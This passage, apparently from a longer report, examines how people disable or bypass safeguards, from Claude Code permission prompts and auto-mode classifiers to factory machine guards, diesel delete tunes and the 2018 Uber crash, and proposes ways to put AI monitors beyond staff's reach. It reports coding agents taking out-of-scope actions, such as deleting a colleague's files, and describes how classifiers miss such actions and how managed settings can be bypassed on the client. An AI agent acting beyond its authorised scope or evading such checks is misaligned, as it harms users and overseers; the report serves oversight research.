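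A manager's approval makes a tool legitimate only if the company lets managers approve software. At the multinational, 29 interviewees said that managers decided who could access data, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Kirlappos and colleagues concluded that line managers were complicit in shadow security because they, too, put productivity first, much as some factory managers tolerate disabled machine guards. So a rule that makes direct managers responsible for keeping an agent's monitor on would give that job to people who may want the monitor turned off.

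### From unapproved tools to disabled safeguards

The surveys measured how many employees use unapproved AI, so their figure of a third does not tell us how many would disable a safeguard on approved AI. The motive is probably the same in both cases, however. People turn to unapproved tools when the approved ones are slow, awkward or inadequate, and a monitor that keeps halting legitimate claims gives the insurer's staff the same complaint. When 1Password asked employees why they had downloaded applications without checking with IT, most answers concerned convenience and productivity. Only 4% said they had not known they needed to ask.

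The older interviews contain more direct evidence. Employees renamed files to get them past a filter and borrowed colleagues' logins, both of which defeat safeguards on approved systems. These employees had no technical privileges and said they meant no harm. Employees today may be giving AI tools new powers, also without meaning harm. In BlackFog's survey, 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. Anyone who connects a chatbot to the company's email or customer records may have created an agent with no safeguards, though BlackFog's question would also cover much more limited connections.

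Staff have less opportunity to disable AI safeguards than to use shadow IT. Anyone with a phone can open a personal chatbot account and leave the employer little evidence, but few people can switch off the insurer's monitor, and a record may name whoever does. These differences suggest that a smaller proportion of staff will disable safeguards than use unapproved tools.

Oversight of an AI agent can fail even if a smaller proportion of employees bypass it than use shadow IT, because one change to the monitor affects every claim the agent handles. A claims handler who uses a personal chatbot mainly endangers the files they paste into it. Suppose ten people can switch off the monitor, each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them does it that year is about 40%.

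Unapproved tools may reduce the pressure on safeguards. An employee who can take an awkward task to a private chatbot has no need to tamper with the company's agent. If the insurer then blocks outside tools and requires everyone to use the approved agent, employees who would have used a chatbot will have to work within the agent's limits, and more of them may press the developer to loosen those limits. A fall in shadow AI could come with a rise in disabled safeguards. A better agent would remove many of the reasons for using outside tools, but if its monitor obstructed their work, employees would still be tempted to remove the monitor.

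Programmers who use coding agents don't face the same limits on working around security rules, since they can often loosen the safeguards on their own machines without asking an administrator. Usage data from those agents record what people did with the safeguards, which surveys of unapproved tools can't do.

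## How often people switch off the checks on coding agents

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission requests after getting too many. A fatigued programmer may approve everything a coding agent asks to do, or tell it to stop asking. Anthropic can see how often both happen in its coding agent, Claude Code, and the figures it published in 2026 are the most direct evidence on how people treat an AI agent's safeguards.

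### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked a person before it edited files or ran most commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but when the agent presents a plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

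The contrast is suggestive, but someone may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring to build the feature another way. Most commands are also harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. The form of the prompt probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of edits give the user much more information.

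Many users have reduced the prompts or turned them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. 25% of interactive sessions (those with a person at the keyboard) started with all prompts off.

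The security company UpGuard (2026) also found broad permissions in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that programmers had left public on GitHub. Of these, 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking and 14.5% let it run any Python program. Only 1.1% contained any prohibition, although a project's shared settings or an employer's central settings may have contained others. Programmers usually keep such files private, so those who published them may be less careful than most.

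Some of these broad permissions began as suggestions from the product. UpGuard explains that the rule Claude Code offers to save after repeated approvals must be broad enough to cover slightly different commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. A permission that a programmer saves in a hurry can last for months.

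Anthropic's figures do not measure circumvention. A person working alone may turn off the prompts on their own machine, and an employer may permit it inside an isolated container. Anthropic does not report how many of the sessions without prompts ran in isolation, or how many broke an employer's rules. Isolation seems to influence people's choices. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

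*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval, which lets an agent act without prompting the user, contributed to 80. This doesn't show how risky the practice is, because people don't file incident reports when a session goes well. According to the paper, prompts are so numerous and uninformative that they drive users to allow everything.

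### What changes with experience

People rely on automatic approval more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025 and was published five months after that date, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip manual approval from the start, in which case experience explains only part of the increase.

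Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a reasonable way to supervise an agent, but the reasons for interrupting only partly support this explanation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the main reasons. An interruption can also come too late, because the agent can delete something before the user notices.

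Programmers give mixed accounts of how carefully they check permission requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 107 others. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said that with a job due in three hours, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. The participants were volunteers, and people tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

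### The planted command

Anthropic also ran an experiment to see whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

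The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier had let through. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point, and neither would have stopped the remaining 110 commands.

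Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session; many may never have been reading the prompts.

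The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose, which could have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default in a product it sells.

People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of those actions.

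Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third concerned something the user had not asked for. A programmer may see hundreds of technical prompts, nearly all harmless, and has much less reason to expect a bad one. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to what people can notice in general, though it may be fairly accurate for a stream of routine commands. Even under Yan's easier conditions, people let through about 40% of the overreach.

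### A classifier in place of the prompt

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, though administrators can set a different one for their organisation.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound justified. A quick first pass clears most actions, and a slower second pass rechecks those the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer route or asks the user how to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual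 approval. Auto mode also sets aside standing permissions broad enough to let the agent run any program, which restores a check that many users had removed.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

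These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. If, for example, the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

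In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. In response, Anthropic made changes that cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

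Independent researchers found far higher error rates on tasks whose limits the user had left unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 such tasks, and auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user could reasonably expect. This was partly because the classifier does not review edits to files inside the project, and agents could often use such edits to get the same result. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test later versions of three products. The checker in OpenAI's Codex missed 93% of the out-of-scope actions that its own agent proposed. The checker in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, missed 80%, and Claude Code's missed 54%.

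| Test of Claude Code's classifier | What it reviewed | Bad actions let through | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach and 10,000 ordinary actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 160 actions from tasks with unclear limits | 70% | 32% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, November | 76 actions from tasks with unclear limits | 54% | 37% |

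The results differ mainly because the tests posed different problems. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments without saying whose files it may delete. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had gathered. The person who made the request might well have known the rule, so a careful human reviewer still has an advantage in such cases.

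Writing the rule down removes much of that advantage. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch, Claude Code's checker missed two of the 24 out-of-scope actions, compared with 16 on a rerun without the sentence. It blocked only 2% of legitimate actions, down from 42%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answers, so the limits were complete and correct, which a company's written rules may not be.

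Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file to take control of the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even with permission prompts off and no classifier, so the test shows little about how much the classifier helps. Willison welcomed the result and asked for more independent confirmation.

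### Checks that people leave on

A weaker check can prevent more harm than a strict one if people switch it off less often. Suppose careful human review would stop 90 of every 100 dangerous actions, but programmers tolerate it for only 40% of their work, so it stops 36. A classifier that catches 60 of every 100 and stays on for 90% of the work would stop 54. In practice the strict check may do worse, since people who leave approval prompts on often don't read them.

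According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto said it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. The classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of their sessions. This is one customer's account in a company announcement, and Anthropic's figure of 25% of sessions without prompts dates from before the change of default, so it is not yet known whether fewer people now turn the checks off.

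Users can also tire of a classifier. Blocking 0.4% of ordinary actions is probably tolerable, but a programmer whose work resembles the unclear tasks might have a third of their legitimate actions blocked. Such false alarms use up the effort people are willing to put into security, and users can switch out of auto mode. Stating the agent's limits in advance helps because it reduces both false alarms and missed violations.

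Asking fewer questions may not make people more attentive. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and left participants to decide on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. People still approved 46% of the overreach. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found in a simulation with assumed rates of fatigue that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter.

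Giving people better options in permission prompts may help more. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. The researchers built an alternative that let people stop the interruptions without giving the agent unlimited access, by attaching limits to a permission, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this alternative, though the study was small.

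The imagined insurer could apply this to the monitor that keeps halting legitimate claims. If the monitor returned a doubtful payment to the agent with a reason, the agent could often fix the problem, for instance by finding a missing receipt, and the developer would hear fewer complaints. The insurer could reserve human approval for a few actions, such as paying into a bank account the policyholder has never used. A reviewer who gets three of these requests a day has time to read them, and each should state the amount and the recipient in plain words. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

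## Disabled safeguards on machines and vehicles: production pressure and profit

Factory workers were disabling safeguards long before anyone used an AI agent. Many machines have an interlocked guard, a door or cover with a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens it. A worker can defeat the switch by inserting a spare copy of the part normally attached to the door, so the machine runs with the door open. Workers do this even though they may injure their own hands. Accident insurers, environmental regulators and crash investigators have studied disabled safeguards for years, and their findings help explain when people disable a safeguard that slows paid work.

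### Bypassed guards in German factories

Germany's statutory accident insurers suspected from their own investigations that workers often bypassed guards, but they had no reliable estimate. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used two questionnaires to try to produce one. About 1,000 safety experts gave their general assessment in the first, and the second recorded details of about 200 machines. According to a press release from the insurers' association, now called DGUV, the experts estimated that 37% or more of stationary industrial machines had bypassed protective devices, some permanently and others only during certain tasks.

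Most of the affected machines were recent and carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements, so old equipment was not the cause. In some cases the supplier had explained how to defeat the safeguard and provided the tools.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a second survey, which ran from 2020 to 2022 and drew 839 responses, mostly from workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily for a particular task on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. DGUV considers the permanent cases especially dangerous because they also endanger people who do not know the safeguard is off.

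These are estimates from self-selected respondents. DGUV recruited people at trade fairs and seminars, through journals and on social media, so those with a particular interest in the problem were probably more likely to answer. The estimates also varied widely.

The fall from 37% to 27.2% is therefore weak evidence of progress. DGUV now describes the 2006 result as more than a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines, which is a different measure from a share of all industrial machines. If the older figure mainly reflects metalworking, the closest comparison in the new survey is the 39.6% estimate for wood and metal companies. However, 57.3% of respondents believed the problem had declined over the previous ten years, and 18.5% believed it had grown.

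Survey respondents most often said that people defeat safeguards when troubleshooting (63.3%), followed by setting up machines (52.1%) and repairing them (51.1%). In all three tasks, a worker may need to watch a moving part closely, which a closed guard prevents. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches through a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to workers finding such devices less of a hindrance.

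*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) describes how safety staff at four companies tried out a checklist of 72 incentives to bypass a safeguard. The incentives include false alarms, a blocked view of the work, and easy access to the software and switches that control the safeguard. At one company, staff rated the likelihood of workers bypassing a conveyor's locked enclosure as high when clearing a jam, but only moderate during maintenance and weekly cleaning. These ratings are judgements that nobody checked against what workers did, but they suggest that a safeguard can cause little trouble in ordinary production and still be at risk of being bypassed whenever a machine jams.

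### Managers who tolerate it

In the later German survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Only 16.9% were certain this had not happened. DGUV compared the two groups, treating the first as companies where managers tolerate the defeating of safeguards, at least sometimes.

| Respondents' reports | Managers tolerate defeating | Managers do not |
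|---|---|---|
| Machines with a safeguard defeated temporarily or permanently | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a safeguard defeated permanently | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies where defeating had caused an accident | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The comparison cannot establish DGUV's conclusion that managers have an immense influence, partly because of how the survey measured tolerance. Managers have more chances to learn of a defeated guard in a company with many of them, so defeated guards and managers' knowledge of them would be correlated even if managers' attitudes had no effect. Some managers who knew may also have stopped the practice. An accident usually leads to an investigation, which can reveal that a superior knew, and this could explain part of the difference in accidents.

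Company size could also explain some of the gap. In firms with fewer than 50 employees, 59.1% of respondents knew of a case that a manager was aware of, compared with 45% in large companies. The small firms also had a higher share of machines with defeated safeguards, 37.1% against 23.1%. They may have less money for machines with a safe setting for repairs.

Even so, management's tolerance of defeated safeguards probably matters. A propped-open guard is easy to see, and workers who notice the supervisor walking past it will conclude that output comes first. When DGUV asked what would prevent people from defeating safeguards, 66.9% of respondents chose a clear commitment by management. Only "intelligent" safeguards, such as controls that detect when someone has defeated them, were more popular. Most respondents work in safety and would naturally like more support from management, but they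 also see what happens without it.

Staff can also learn to defeat safeguards from people outside the company. Of the respondents, 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's own employees do it, typically while installing or testing a machine, and several said that fitters had shown staff how. Claude Code's offers to save broad permissions may have a similar effect on programmers, since people tend to assume that a supplier would not suggest something unsafe.

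### Diesel pickups and the sellers of "delete tunes"

Removing a safeguard can also be a business. A modern diesel pickup has filters, catalysts and software that cut its emissions, and American law forbids anyone to disable them. Some owners disable them anyway to avoid maintenance costs, save fuel or gain power. They usually need a "delete tune", software that reprograms the engine to run without the controls. It also overrides the truck's diagnostic system, so the warning light stays off even with the equipment gone.

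The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates how many trucks people stripped in this way between 2009 and 2019. The agency used sales records it had collected while investigating the trade. Sellers generally lock each copy of the software to a single vehicle, so the agency counted one truck for every copy sold, which gave 352,109 trucks. For products whose sales it could see only through distributors, it assumed the records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of total sales and scaled them up, which brought the estimate to 557,478. That is about 15% of the large diesel pickups sold with emissions controls.

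The agency expected these trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, over their remaining lives. That is as much as nine million additional pickups with working controls would emit. About half of the owners had removed the controls by the time their truck was three years old, so many of them were probably not reacting to worn-out equipment. New filters can also cause problems, however.

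EPA warned that its figure was not a national estimate. The figure left out 12 products for which the agency had no sales data, other kinds of vehicle, and trucks whose owners had disabled only some of the controls. In the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart*, an analyst said "No one really knows" how widespread tampering was. He cited an EPA staff member's estimate that as many as 40% of all diesel trucks could have been tampered with.

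Investigators concentrated on sellers because there were far fewer of them than owners. Rudy's Performance Parts, a company in North Carolina, sold or installed more than 250,000 defeat devices, meaning parts or software that disable emissions controls, between 2014 and 2019. According to EPA's *Rudy's Performance Parts, Inc., and Aaron Rudolf Clean Air Act Settlement*, the company and its owner agreed to a civil penalty of $7 million and received criminal fines totalling $3 million. Together, these come to about $40 a device, while the law in 2020 allowed a civil penalty of up to $4,819 a device. The government accepted less because the company and its owner could not afford more. A penalty limited by ability to pay can still be severe, but this one came at least five years after the sales, and EPA's summary of the settlement does not mention any duty to repair customers' trucks.

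Enforcement has also proved easy to reverse. EPA made stopping defeat devices a national priority in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, according to *Schaeffer Written Testimony* (2025). In January 2026, in his second term, the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop their criminal cases against sellers, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. Trump has also pardoned some of those convicted. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) reports that public health advocates are alarmed, while industry representatives say truckers and parts makers needed more workable rules. The ban on tampering itself has not changed, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Freedom to Fix* (2026).

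Many diesel trucks need a special fluid to clean their exhaust, and under existing rules the engine loses performance if the driver lets it run out. In July 2026 EPA proposed removing this protection too. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which seven other environmental groups also signed, argues that ending the slowdown would encourage tampering. The groups calculate that if just 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles could rise by as much as 38% between 2027 and 2055. They oppose the proposal, and the 2% is an assumption, but their reasoning about incentives is sound. The slowdown gives drivers a reason of their own to keep the safeguard working, because otherwise they would be spending money on fluid that mainly benefits other people.

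### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set both to switch off whenever its own driving system was in control.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, gives two technical reasons for this decision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread signals from the other. The car's brakes also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Soon after the crash, Uber said its aim was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according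 to Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018).

Uber's replacement was in some respects weaker than the system Uber had switched off. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, because the company feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

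The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time it changed the classification. It did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited for one second. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

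Volvo later simulated how its own braking system would have performed on 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle supported the result. In that test, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

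With Volvo's braking off, the remaining safeguard was the person in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

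Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried a second employee, who noted unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that simplified the task, Uber removed the second employee, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have noticed Herzberg and would have made it harder for the driver to watch television.

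Uber also had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. It also pointed out that people monitor automation very poorly and become less attentive the more reliable it is. Anthropic's testers may have been inattentive for the same reason.

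Uber had an understandable reason for each of these decisions. It wanted to avoid radar interference and false alarms, and to test more cars. But each one made the driver's attention more important, and Uber had no safety division to consider their combined effect. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

Uber resumed testing nine months later with the Volvo braking switched on. Its engineers had moved their radar to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command took priority. The conflict between the systems had therefore been solvable, although Uber was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

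Uber had the right to configure its test cars, so switching off the Volvo braking was not circumvention. No official had reviewed the decision, because Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person on board.

### What carries over to AI agents

The percentages from factories and pickups cannot predict how often people will disable an AI agent's safeguards. A machine guard gets in the way of many workers every day, whereas only a few people at the imagined insurer can switch off the monitor. The circumstances in which factory workers disable guards are a better guide. If the same pattern holds, the developer will be most tempted to switch off the monitor while looking for a fault, for example to find out why it keeps halting legitimate claims.

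A temporary change of this kind can easily become permanent. Suppose the developer searches for faults twelve times a year and switches the monitor off for two hours each time, so the agent runs without it for 24 hours a year. If the developer forgets to switch the monitor back on once, and nobody notices for 90 days, that adds about 2,160 hours. The lapse would be harder to notice than an open guard in a factory, which the next worker might see, because the insurer's agent would go on paying claims as usual, perhaps a little faster.

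Software also makes safeguards much less work to disable. Somebody has to go to each factory machine to bridge its switch, and a delete tune normally works on only one truck. But the insurer's administrator could switch off the monitor for every agent at once, from home. Uber's decision was closer to the administrator's case, because it applied to every test car that ran its driving system, including the 40 based in Tempe.

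An administrator could also restore the monitor just before an inspection and remove it again afterwards, so an inspector who finds the insurer's monitor running learns little about whether it was running on the night of the storm. Carmakers have misled regulators in a similar way. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to using defeat devices to cheat emissions tests, and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

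In other respects software makes the problem easier. Unlike an ordinary machine guard, a computer can automatically record who changed a setting and when. A company that discovers a disabled monitor can restore it everywhere within minutes, whereas hundreds of thousands of stripped pickups would each need new parts. But these advantages require that someone outside the group that made the change can see the record.

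EPA's strategy of pursuing sellers would be difficult to copy for AI agents. Truck owners had to buy a product whose main purpose was illegal, and those sales left invoices. An administrator can often disable an agent's monitor with a setting that came with the product and has legitimate uses. To act against the supply, a regulator would have to persuade or require providers to restrict that setting.

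People who disable an agent's safeguards also risk less personally than factory workers do. Many factory workers defeat machine guards even though they could be injured, while the insurer's developer risks at most a reprimand or dismissal. In this respect, the factory figures may underestimate the temptation to disable an agent's safeguards.

Managers' tolerance of a disabled monitor may also be harder to detect. A factory supervisor who walks past an open guard every day cannot plausibly claim not to have seen it, but the insurer's director of claims would see only a shorter queue and might not ask why. A manager could benefit from a disabled monitor for months without having to decide whether to allow it.

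## Putting safeguards out of staff's reach

An AI agent's safeguards are tamper-resistant if they are hard to alter, which depends mainly on who has the technical power to turn them off. A payment limit that any claims handler can raise offers almost no resistance. If only an administrator can raise it, it stops the handlers, and if a second person must agree, it also stops an administrator acting alone. The provider can also control the limit, or the company can build it into hardware. Someone can always change a safeguard, so a company has to decide whom to trust with that power and how quickly that person can respond when a change is justified.

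### From the user to an administrator

A safeguard that users can switch off still prevents accidents, because many people leave a useful check on, but it does not stop anyone in a hurry. If the insurer's claims handlers controlled all four safeguards, a handler facing a long queue could raise the payment limit, give the agent another tool, pause the monitor and delete the log entries that recorded these changes.

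Centrally managed settings let an administrator, rather than each developer, control the safeguards. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains how an employer can place a policy file for Claude Code in a system folder on every developer's computer. This file overrides the developer's own settings. It can disable the mode that skips permission prompts and make Claude Code ignore every permission that developers have set themselves.

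OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a similar system for Codex. It distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change, but only until the program next starts. An administrator who mistakes a default for a requirement will believe a safeguard is locked when it is not. In Claude Code, for instance, the employer's choice of model is only a default, so developers can pick another for a session unless the administrator also restricts the list of models. Some locks also work in one version of a product but not another. According to Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)*, the command-line version of the company's coding agent enforces restrictions on accounts, but the desktop version does not.

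Managed settings stop a developer who has ordinary rights on the computer, but one with administrator rights, which programmers often need to install software, can edit the policy file. Employers can respond with device-management software that restores the original file on a schedule. If it does so once a day, the developer can work without the policy for up to a day at a time.

An employer can also have Anthropic's servers send out the policy. Only an owner of the company's account can then edit it, and a change to the copy on a developer's machine lasts only until the next successful download, usually within an hour. But the program that applies the policy runs on the developer's machine, and Anthropic calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer that the employer does not manage, a developer can bypass it without administrator rights. For example, the program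 skips the download if the developer sets it to reach the model through another cloud company.

The employer also has to decide what happens when a machine fails to download the policy. By default, a machine that has never downloaded it can start Claude Code anyway. An administrator can make the program exit instead, but then developers cannot start work when they cannot reach Anthropic's servers.

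At the insurer, managed settings could put the list of permitted tools and the monitor outside the developer's control. They would not further protect the payment limit and the log, which administrators already control. A safeguard's location also matters, and OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. The insurer's payment limit is inside the payment system, so it would hold back a large payout even if someone had disabled every check on the agent. However, none of these measures restrains the administrator, or a director of claims who can give the administrator orders.

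### Requiring two people to agree

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. A company can keep an agent's configuration in a shared store of files, let the developer propose changes there, and require a colleague to approve each change before software copies it to the live agent. Nobody should be able to edit the live agent directly, because that would make the review optional. In May 2025, somebody bypassed xAI's review procedure for Grok's instructions.

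The insurer could have its finance staff approve changes to the payment limit, and its risk department approve changes to the tool list and the monitor. It could let the log server's administrator keep the machine running but require an internal auditor to approve any deletion.

Requiring a second person to approve changes to the monitor stops someone who acts on impulse or in secret. Suppose ten people each have a 5% chance of trying to disable the monitor in a given year. If a second person would agree to one in five of those attempts, each person's chance of succeeding falls to 1%, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from about 40% to about 10%. If the reviewer approves every change without reading it, that chance goes back to about 40%. The reviewer should answer to a different director from the person proposing the change.

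Somebody also has to run the approval software, and that person may be able to suspend the approval rule, make a change and then restore the rule. The insurer can give this job to someone who neither builds the agent nor benefits from faster claims.

A deployment gate is a program that tests each new version of a system and blocks any that fail. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 such tests based on the EU's AI Act. Among other things, they check that irreversible actions wait for human approval and that reviewers have enough capacity for their queue. In two business deployments, the tests found everything a manual expert audit had found, with about 75% less labour.

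The insurer's gate could block a release if the payment limit was above 500 dollars, the agent had an unlisted tool, or the monitor or the log was off. It would block a release if a developer had removed the monitor while looking for a fault and forgotten to restore it.

A gate that runs only at release misses later changes. Paul and Nandy describe a credit-advice chatbot whose rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9% three weeks after its assessment, because the team has rebuilt the document collection it draws on. Their framework therefore repeats some checks while the system runs and requires a new assessment when the documents change. A gate's strictness also depends on its thresholds. Paul and Nandy want companies to state and justify each threshold, which helps reviewers notice lax ones, but anyone who can edit the tests on their own can still let a bad version through.

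### Safeguards on the provider's servers

A provider can run filters and monitors on its own servers, where they check each request to the model and each answer. Nobody at the deployer, including its directors, can then switch them off without the provider's consent. For example, Microsoft's customers need Microsoft's consent to turn off its content filters.

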